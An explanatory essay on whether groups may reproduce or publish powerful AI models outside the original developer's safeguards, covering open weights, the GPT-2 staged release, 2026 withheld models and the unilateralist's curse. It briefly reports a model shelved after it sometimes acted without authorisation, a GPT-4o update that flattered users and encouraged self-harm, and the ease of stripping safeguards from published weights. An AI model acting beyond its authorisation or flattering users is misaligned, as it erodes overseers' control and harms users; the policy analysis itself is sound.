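# The ethics of reproducing or releasing powerful AI models outside their developer's safeguards

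## What a developer's safety work consists of, and how a model comes to be used without it

A large company trains a powerful AI model and offers it only through an online service, where the company filters requests, monitors for abuse and closes the accounts of users who break its rules. Some months later, a small team builds an equally capable model. The team has no such service, nor the staff to monitor one, and is considering putting the model on a public website where anyone can download it.

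AI developers have argued over cases of this kind since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of a text generator called GPT-2. The company in the example is the original developer, which built the model first and set the limits on its use. The team is a reproducing group, meaning a later group that rebuilds, copies or modifies a model, or builds one of equal ability. Whether the team may publish, and what it would owe other people if it did, depends partly on technical facts, including which of the company's precautions are copied along with the model and which exist only on the company's servers.

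### Weights, training and hosting

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so for practical purposes the file of weights is the model, and whoever holds that file can run the model and alter it.

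*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower material to make it good at a particular job or to shape how it behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

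Hosting a model means running it on a computer so that someone can use it, and this is far cheaper. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, at about $256,000, before servers and electricity. A group can also rent machines from a cloud provider, or pay another company to do the hosting. Some small models run on a personal computer, but the weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Running them takes a server with several high-end chips, which rules out most hobbyists but not a medium-sized business or a well-funded criminal group.

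Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can then run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### The parts of safety work

Safety work is everything the original developer does to prevent harm: testing the model, training it to refuse certain requests, filtering, monitoring and limiting access. Some of this work changes the weights and so produces built-in safeguards. The most familiar example is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline requests such as help with a weapon. Before fine-tuning, a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

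How well the second approach works depends on the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which filtering the data sharply cut a model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk, and another in which a version of the method had no useful effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The paper leaves the question open for hacking, because the knowledge attackers use is so hard to separate from the knowledge defenders use. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing the weights of its newer model, as Constantin reported in October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). There is reason to be careful with this claim, because filtering may not work for hacking and because Moonshot, which wants customers to adopt the model, gains if people believe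 it.

Service safeguards are the protections that a provider runs around the model. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and account bans. The provider can also patch or withdraw a faulty model. All of these safeguards depend on users reaching the model through the provider's own machines. A developer may publish its filters together with the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

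Every copy of a model includes its built-in safeguards, but anyone who has the weights can remove them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this relatively easy.

Testing fits neither category because it produces knowledge about one version of a model in one setting, and that knowledge protects people only if somebody acts on it. The small team can learn very little about the bare weights from a test that found no problems in the company's filtered service. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seems to accept this point. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, under which it plans to turn off the service protections when it tests any model it might offer for download.

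Developers combine these measures because each of them fails fairly often. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Those tests are a year old and later systems may do better, but the small team's unguarded model should be compared with a service whose safeguards often fail, not with a perfectly safe one.

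Structured access, one of two forms of limited access often discussed in debates about release, means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the weights. The service may be a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. As Solaiman and colleagues explain, an API provider can check who its users are, limit how fast they send requests and cut them off. It could not run service safeguards without this control over access. But users have to trust the provider with their data, and the provider can change the model they are using without notice.

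Staged release means releasing weaker versions first, or serving fewer users first, and widening access as evidence comes in. The decision to widen access has to depend on that evidence. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, and that within three days demand had exceeded its computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscribers. The release had two stages, but with a ten-day gap and a date promised in advance, Moonshot left itself little room to learn anything that might have changed its plans. DeepSeek's policy comes closer to the idea, at least on paper. According to Inc. Russia, the company is considering staged publication for models that match or beat the best open-weight systems in a dangerous area but still trail the best closed ones.

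### Five routes to a model without its safeguards

The small team in the example used independent reproduction, which means building a model of equal ability with one's own code, data and computing power. Because the team uses no part of the original model, none of the developer's safeguards carry over, and the new model has only the protections the team gives it. Few small teams could afford to train a model from scratch at the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models, and a team short of money would more likely look for a cheaper method.

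Distillation is cheaper. A developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of another, excluding the unreported cost of pre-training the student. A student may pick up some of its teacher's refusals if the outputs it learned from contained any, but it does not inherit the teacher's filters and monitoring. Companies commonly distill their own models, but the practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to somebody else. Anthropic, which sells a competing model, and US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

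Other people can obtain the original model through a leak or theft of its weights, for example if an employee copies the file or an intruder breaks into the servers. The copy keeps its built-in safeguards unless the new holder removes them, but it does not include the service safeguards.

A group can download an open-weight model without having to steal it, then modify it and pass the result on. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users also weakened a model's safety behaviour, accidentally, while adapting it to a new task, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

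The remaining route is to host an open-weight model as released, without adding filters. The built-in safeguards stay in place, but no one monitors how the model is used. In a joint paper, Microsoft and Nvidia warn businesses that once the weights are public, provider-run safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). The warning is sound, but both companies have a stake in the subject, since Microsoft sells cloud hosting and security products and Nvidia sells the chips that run the models.

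| Route | Safeguards that survive | Did the original developer consent? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reproduction | None of the original ones; only what the reproducing group builds itself | Usually not asked | Yes, until the group publishes the weights |
| Distillation | Perhaps some refusals that the student imitates; no service safeguards | Yes for a company's own models; no in the disputed cases | Yes, until the group publishes the weights |
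| Leak or theft of weights | Built-in safeguards, until a holder removes them; no service safeguards | No | Only by recovering every copy, which is rarely realistic |
| Modification of an open-weight model | Whatever built-in safeguards the modifier leaves intact; no service safeguards | Yes to downloading and usually to modifying; not necessarily to removing safeguards | Yes while the modified copy stays private; no once it circulates |
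| Hosting an open-weight model without filters | Built-in safeguards; no service safeguards | Yes, within the licence | The host can add filters or shut down; the original weights remain public |

The developer's consent is a poor guide to how dangerous a release is. A company that hosts Kimi K3 without filters may have Moonshot's permission and still offer the public a model that nobody monitors. A team that reproduces a closed model without asking anyone could build better safeguards than the original developer had. Licences don't ensure safe use either. The Kimi K3 licence terms reported by The Indian Express cover revenue and branding. Meta's licences did forbid military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

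### Building, using and releasing

Arguments about these cases often treat three separate acts as one: building the model, using it privately on the team's own machines for the team's own purposes, and releasing it, which in this debate mostly means publishing the weights. A reason for one act does not automatically justify the next. If the team built its model to find out whether a cheaper training method works, it had its answer when training finished, and it needs a separate reason to publish the weights.

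Building a powerful model can lead to harm because it creates a file worth stealing and may show others that such a model is possible. Private use can also hurt outsiders if the people in charge misuse the model or lose control of it, which is partly why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says outside authorities should know when companies' internal use of AI crosses regulatory thresholds. In both cases, though, a known group holds the model and can stop building or using it. That group can also offer structured access, a middle option between keeping the model to itself and giving it away. According to Exame, DeepSeek's policy is explicit that approval to offer a model through the website or API does not authorise publication of the weights. DeepSeek has a financial interest in this distinction, since customers who cannot download a model must pay to use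 it.

Release is the hardest of the three acts to justify, mainly because it is permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI cases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model was eventually pulled but still circulates.

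A group that releases a model's weights needs stronger evidence beforehand than a company that hosts its model, because the release is permanent. The company can fix a mistake quickly. The group would have to be right the first time, and about modified versions as well as the model it tested, because other people will go on modifying the weights for years. It would also be unlikely to hear about its mistakes, since it would have no logs or list of users. Most of the people who would bear the risk also had no part in the decision.

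One reply is that publishing a model does not put it in everyone's hands. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which is whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. A model the size of Kimi K3 is out of reach for most would-be criminals, and many users will get to it through cloud companies that can run filters of their own. I would not lean on this very hard — 

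renting a server is easy, and a single capable group is enough to do serious harm or to make a smaller version that runs on ordinary machines.

Permanence also has benefits, because nobody can take a published model away from a hospital or laboratory that relies on it, or quietly change how it behaves. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. How much the permanence of a release should count against it therefore depends on what the model can do. When DeepSeek published v3.2 in December 2025, apparently without safety testing, Transformer wrote that skipping the tests, if that is what happened, was extremely irresponsible. The same article judged that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Both judgements can be right, because a developer that skips the tests doesn't know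 whether the model it is releasing is dangerous.

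## Whether one developer's decision to withhold a model binds others

The large company in the example might well ask the small team not to publish its model. AI researchers argued for most of 2019 about whether anyone has to honour such a request, because OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2 and several other groups found they could build it themselves. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, but the case is unusually well documented. Shevlane interviewed people on nearly every side of it for his Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*.

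### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that can write about a page of fairly coherent prose by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version with 117 million parameters, together with a technical paper and some code. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

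OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, such as false news stories, spam and messages impersonating real people. It described the decision to withhold the model as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but withheld it to keep the number of groups able to publish it small at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

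In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release. It published a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it thought many others could already train an equally good model, and gave the two larger versions to selected research partners. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then, OpenAI reported, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. Some of its partners' results were worrying. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times, although a person had selected the samples.

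OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, when its evidence about misuse was mixed. The Middlebury Institute, one of the partners, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases. OpenAI was also more willing to release the full model because the Cornell group's readers gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public.

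### Connor Leahy's replica

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing power from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed, and that GPT-2's reputation as dangerous had made copying it more attractive.

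Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of the researchers who built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation campaigns. This swayed Leahy somewhat, but he still planned to release his model.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded Leahy not to release his model. Shlegeris conceded that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but argued that the precedent mattered more. He said somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be used to letting one another take their time. A week after announcing his plan to release the model, Leahy (2019) said in *The Hacker Learns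 to Trust* that he would keep it private, though he still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2 itself.

By this point Leahy also knew that his copy of GPT-2 was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On LAMBADA, a test that requires the model to follow a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the replica 109.47. Leahy did not think his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released. But he thought its faults were easy to fix, and that someone might save computing time by starting from his weights.

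Leahy later described his restraint as mostly symbolic, a way to signal good-faith cooperation. One commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested less charitably that, after an embarrassing failure, a principled refusal to publish was the choice that made him look best. That may be part of the explanation, but Leahy also said that learning of the failure had at first pushed him towards release, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. His case is good evidence that someone with no ties to a developer can be persuaded to cooperate, but we can infer little from it about whether he would have withheld a model that worked, which would have been much harder to give up.

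### The groups that followed OpenAI and the groups that did not

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replica with its weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. The replica scored slightly worse than the original on most tests but better than anything OpenAI had yet released.

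The students said they published because OpenAI's delay offered little protection when so many people could replicate GPT-2, and because models of this kind were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. They had emailed GPT-2's creators with technical questions and received no reply. They did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy staff.

Other groups with similar models took various positions between Leahy's and that of the Brown students. The table follows Shevlane's account.

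| Group | Model | What it published before OpenAI's full release | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Weak replica of GPT-2 | Code, no weights | To support a norm of caution |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, a generator of news articles | Code, small models and detectors in May; the largest model in September | Some colleagues thought the large model dangerous; by September similar ones were public |
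| Hugging Face | Its own version of GPT-2 | Nothing larger than OpenAI had released | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed |
| AI21 Labs | HAIM, a text generator | A small version | Respect for colleagues, though it thought the risk overstated |
| Nvidia | Megatron, over five times GPT-2's size | Training code, no weights | To avoid bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Brown University students | OpenGPT-2 | Weights and training data in August | Replication was easy; the model would help detection |
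| Salesforce | CTRL, slightly larger than GPT-2 | Weights in September | Reproducible science and work on countermeasures |

Few of these groups held back because they agreed with OpenAI about the danger. AI21 openly disagreed but followed anyway, and Hugging Face told Shevlane that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon in any case. The groups mostly deferred to OpenAI's judgement out of courtesy or caution about their image, so their restraint in the summer of 2019 did little to confirm independently that GPT-2 was risky.

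Commercial interest also affected the groups that published. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained on Google's cloud service. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane that Google gained from research that showed off its own AI chips, and that Google's staff had asked the pair to release their model quietly. Nvidia, which competes with Google in chips, gained from publishing code that made such models easy to train on its hardware. It had much less to gain from publishing the weights, so it gave up little by withholding them.

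Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something comparable to the full model. The delay was short but real, and OpenAI could not have achieved it alone. The other groups that waited were not required to by law or settled custom. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the field did not agree on firm publishing norms that year.

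### The argument for deference

The argument that other groups should follow the original developer's lead has three premises:

1. The developer knows its model better than anyone else does.
2. Developers normally want to release what they build, so a decision to withhold a model is evidence that it is dangerous.
3. Other groups should not defeat a reasonable precaution.

If all three are true, a group that builds an equivalent model should withhold it until the original developer releases its own or the danger has passed.

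The first premise probably holds for the model itself. A small group that reproduces a model may know less about its copy than the original developer could quickly tell it. Leahy, for example, badly overrated his own replica because he had let his training and test data mix and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He needed OpenAI's help to find out how weak the replica was.

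A developer may not know how to predict the ways people will use its model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that AI researchers had no idea how to judge whether a text generator might help topple a government, and that the company was therefore consulting experts on disinformation. Outsiders also learned things directly relevant to the risk. The Grover team, for instance, found that a generator of false news could be adapted into a good detector of it.

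The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that any single organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively. It complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without anything close to a rigorous assessment. That complaint was a fair criticism of the February announcement, but it became less fair as OpenAI brought in partners and reported their results.

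#### Commercial interest

When a company gives up sales because it thinks its model is dangerous, its caution is more believable. But withholding a model can also benefit the company by attracting attention, keeping a technical lead out of competitors' hands and making the company look responsible. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, and that critics accused the company of trying to generate media hype.

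Shevlane explains why this suspicion is hard to dispel. The capability that makes a model risky also earns its laboratory scientific credit, so the laboratory can hardly warn people about the model without seeming to boast. OpenAI added to the suspicion by letting journalists try GPT-2 before most researchers could. Its concern may still have been sincere, but these grounds for suspicion meant that outsiders could infer little from the decision to withhold the model alone and needed to see OpenAI's reasons.

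#### Possible error

OpenAI has since cast doubt on its decision. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes a company post that presented its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. He feared the new account would set a standard under which companies keep releasing models until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

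OpenAI sells access to its models and benefits if people come to see early caution as excessive, while Brundage was defending his own work. His argument is stronger, though. A precaution against an uncertain harm can be sensible even if the harm never happens, and OpenAI had far less evidence in February than it had by November. Still, the lack of known misuse is relevant to the second premise. Other groups have to allow for the possibility that a careful, honest developer is wrong about the danger.

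#### Public mandate

No legislature or regulator asked OpenAI to decide who could use GPT-2. Its decision affected researchers who wanted to study the model and members of the public who might have encountered its output, but neither group had a say. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reasonably wanted independent researchers from universities and companies to reach some agreement before anyone made such a decision.

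Groups that reproduce a withheld model have no mandate to decide for everyone either. The Brown students also made a decision for everyone, and theirs was permanent. OpenAI's lack of a mandate is a reason not to treat its decision as a command, but it doesn't give anyone else a licence to publish.

#### Open science

AI researchers usually publish their models so that others can check and extend the work. Google released the weights of BERT, an important language model, a few months before GPT-2. The EFF warned that if a respected laboratory broke with this custom, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would find it easier to do the same.

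Howard also estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford but many of the people who would have to defend against it could not. Vanya Cohen, the other Brown student, similarly argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

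These are good reasons for giving models to researchers, but weaker reasons for giving them to everybody. The EFF itself mainly asked OpenAI to give academics full access, and the Grover team did roughly that, sending its largest model to researchers who emailed to ask. The team's vetting was minimal (the lead author looked up people's names on Google), but a group could do the same with proper checks.

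Brown's replication also produced a public dataset, OpenWebText, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The students could have published the dataset without the weights, which would have kept much of the scientific benefit but also made further replication easier.

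The third premise depends on whether the precaution is still useful. Eric Zelikman, who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), expected a public copy within a few months but still thought the delay would give lawmakers some chance to respond. Such a delay deserves respect while people are using the time, and less once the time has run out or nobody is using it. A developer who wants others to wait should therefore say what the wait is for. OpenAI promised in February to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it named no date or conditions for releasing the full model.

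### Evidence to weigh or an order to obey

"OpenAI withheld this model, so you should too" can mean that other groups should treat OpenAI's decision as evidence about the danger when they make their own. It can also mean that OpenAI's decision binds them, so they should comply even if they have looked into the danger carefully and disagree.

The first claim is right, and a rough calculation shows how much it can matter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is dangerous, once its developer has withheld it, are:

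odds beforehand × (chance of withholding a dangerous model ÷ chance of withholding a safe one)

Suppose a group reproducing a model initially believes that one in twenty such models would be dangerous to publish (odds of 1 to 19). If the developer would withhold 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, its decision to withhold this one multiplies those odds by nine, raising the probability of danger from 5% to about 32%. If the developer would withhold 45% of safe models because it likes publicity, its decision only doubles the odds, raising the probability to just under 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the evidence from a developer's decision depends on its motives. Even the lower probability might be too high for a release that nobody can reverse.

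The developer's decision also counts for less as evidence once better evidence is available. If the developer publishes its test results, other groups can examine those directly and will learn little more from the decision itself. If a group has run better tests on its own model, it should rely mainly on those. A group like Leahy's, without the skill to test its model properly, has more reason to trust the developer's judgement. Groups have a further reason for restraint when each can act alone, because the most optimistic of them will then decide for all the rest, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

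The second claim, that others must obey the developer's decision, needs some source of authority, and being the first to build a model does not provide it. OpenAI's research partners had an obligation because they had received the larger versions of GPT-2 under a licence that barred them from passing the models on. Leahy and the Brown students had signed no such agreement, though a law, or an agreement between developers that they had chosen to join, could have bound them. Without such a law or agreement, a duty to obey would let the first company to build a model keep competitors out of a market for as long as it liked by calling its own product dangerous.

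OpenAI never claimed this sort of authority. It said that it might be mistaken, and it tried to persuade Leahy with information.

Leahy himself held back for a different reason. He wanted to help establish a practice in which researchers could delay a release without others mocking them or rushing to release first. He wasn't convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous, and he didn't think he had to obey OpenAI. He later helped found EleutherAI, which published large language models of its own, so he clearly did not take his decision as a promise never to release anything.

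His reason supports a duty to consult the original developer, but not to obey it. A reproducing group should tell the developer what it plans, ask why it restricted the model, respond to those reasons, and allow reasonable time for a reply before doing anything permanent. Leahy did most of this, although one LessWrong commenter thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit forum, but did not approach OpenAI's policy team. The Brown students tried to reach OpenAI about technical questions, without success.

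A developer that wants others to wait should also respond when they contact it. Senior people at OpenAI spent an hour with Leahy, and he came away with a much better opinion of the company. OpenAI did not reply to the Brown students, and it is impossible to know whether a reply would have changed their plans.

### Models withheld in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It supported this with a long report on its tests of the model, including tests of hacking skills. The company offered the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers did. It said it would need better safeguards, able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, before it could offer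 models of this class widely. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the programme, quoted this explanation and found the security risks credible.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's announcement of February 2019, because Anthropic published detailed evaluations, explained what the delay was for and named the kind of progress that would end it. Anthropic did have something to gain, since it sells AI models and news that one of them is too powerful for the public is valuable advertising. But a team that had built an equally capable model would still have had to take the warning very seriously, and would have needed good test results of its own before disregarding it.

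It is much more doubtful that Anthropic had the authority to decide for others. By choosing the partners, it also chose who would get a head start in defending their systems. Anthropic explains in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it looked for organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but a private company set it, and people who depended on software outside the programme could not appeal.

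Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it came with safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive biological topics. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, only to a small group including cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

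When a developer releases a model it had withheld, a group that has reproduced the model can't always infer that the danger has passed and that it is free to publish. In 2019 that inference would have been reasonable, because once OpenAI released a given size of GPT-2, anyone could download the weights. Anthropic instead released a guarded service, and said it had waited because the safeguards were not ready. Published weights carry no service safeguards, so the original warning still applies to an unguarded copy. But Anthropic has kept the weights of these models to itself, so a rule that other groups must wait for the developer to publish first could mean that they never publish, which is a heavy restriction to base on one company's word.

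Other developers have less evidence to judge by in the case of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Restricted access alone is weak evidence of danger, because companies also limit early access when they are short of computing power, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3, or when they want to serve their best customers first. How much weight another group should give the restriction depends on Google's reason for it, so the group would need to ask Google.

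OpenAI shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal tests in which the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned launch is expensive, which makes the warning easier to believe. A fault like this in the model's own conduct could cause harm even when the user means well.

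How far the warning applies to other groups depends on how they got their model. Anyone with a leaked copy of GPT-6.1 Astra's weights would have a model with the same fault and should assume the worst. If a group had trained an equally capable model with its own methods, that model might not have the fault. The group would still have good reason to test for it, but if thorough tests found nothing, OpenAI's decision would give it little further reason to withhold the model because of that fault.

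## When several groups decide separately: the unilateralist's curse

Even thorough tests can mislead the group that runs them, and when a developer withholds a model, other groups can usually build an equivalent, as with OpenAI's GPT-2. If each group decides for itself, the model becomes public as soon as one publishes it, however many decide against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that harmful acts will then happen too often, and call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if every group is careful and wants what is best for everyone, because their estimates of what is best can differ.

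One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits spread and ruined large areas of farmland. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the curse also explained why one team of scientists had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory.

### The model

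Suppose that N groups can each publish the same AI model. Let V be the true value of publishing it, positive if the benefits are larger than the harms and negative if they are smaller. No group knows V. Each one forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error unrelated to the other groups' errors, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, a single group publishes with probability

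p = 1 − F(−V)

and at least one of the N groups publishes with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Say that publishing would be harmful, with V = −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error in judging it. A group publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, so:

- one group publishes with probability 1 − 0.841 = 0.16
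- at least one of five publishes with probability 1 − 0.841^5 = 0.58
- at least one of ten publishes with probability 1 − 0.841^10 = 0.82

Now suppose that the model comes out only if at least three of the five groups favour it. There are ten ways to pick three groups out of five and five ways to pick four, so the probability is

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ ≈ 0.03

The same method gives results for other rules, and for a release that would do good.

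| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful release (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One group decides for everyone | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Any one of five can publish | 0.58 | Over 0.99 |
| Any one of ten can publish | 0.82 | Over 0.99 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The average of five estimates must be positive | 0.01 | 0.99 |
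| All five must agree | 0.0001 | 0.42 |

One advantage of letting every group decide for itself is that almost all good releases happen. The majority rule blocks about 3% of them in this example, but it also blocks most of the harmful ones.

The result depends heavily on how good the groups' evidence is. If better testing halves the standard deviation of the errors, the chance that at least one of five groups publishes the harmful model drops from 0.58 to 0.11. But groups that have spent months building a model may well overrate it. If all five overestimate its value by 0.5 on average, the chance rises from 0.58 to 0.84, and a majority vote would approve publication about 17% of the time.

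Several organisations often reach the same capability at about the same time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, in which models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about equally well on practical questions relevant to biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the act, as with published weights.

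The GPT-2 case partly fits this pattern. The Brown students published their replica while the other groups were still holding back models of that size, so the most willing group decided for all of them. The unilateralist's curse model predicts who will decide, but whether the release was a mistake depends on V.

### What the remedies require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, a group that acts for the common good and could act alone should reduce its likelihood of doing so just enough to offset the extra harmful acts the curse would otherwise cause. They describe three ways to follow the principle, which require quite different things of a reproducing group.

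#### Pooling judgments

The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. In the example, averaging five independent estimates cuts the chance of a harmful release to about 1%. To share in this way, a group that reproduces a model would have to tell the original developer and other capable groups that it has the model, show them its test results and consider theirs. Leahy did this to some extent when he talked to OpenAI before deciding.

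Companies have commercial reasons to keep such things secret, and a small team may not know who else has a similar model. Some results, such as a reliable method for removing a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to circulate. Even people who have seen the same evidence sometimes disagree.

#### Raising the threshold

A group that can't talk to the others can require a higher estimated benefit before it releases a model. The idea comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated an item of uncertain value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. A group considering a release should likewise ask what it would be worth if every other capable group had judged it harmful, because its own decision matters only in that case.

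Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far to raise the threshold when releases are neither good nor bad on average. With two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four groups, only if it is above 1. For the harmful release in the example, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four groups publishes from 50% to 9%. A beneficial release with V = +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

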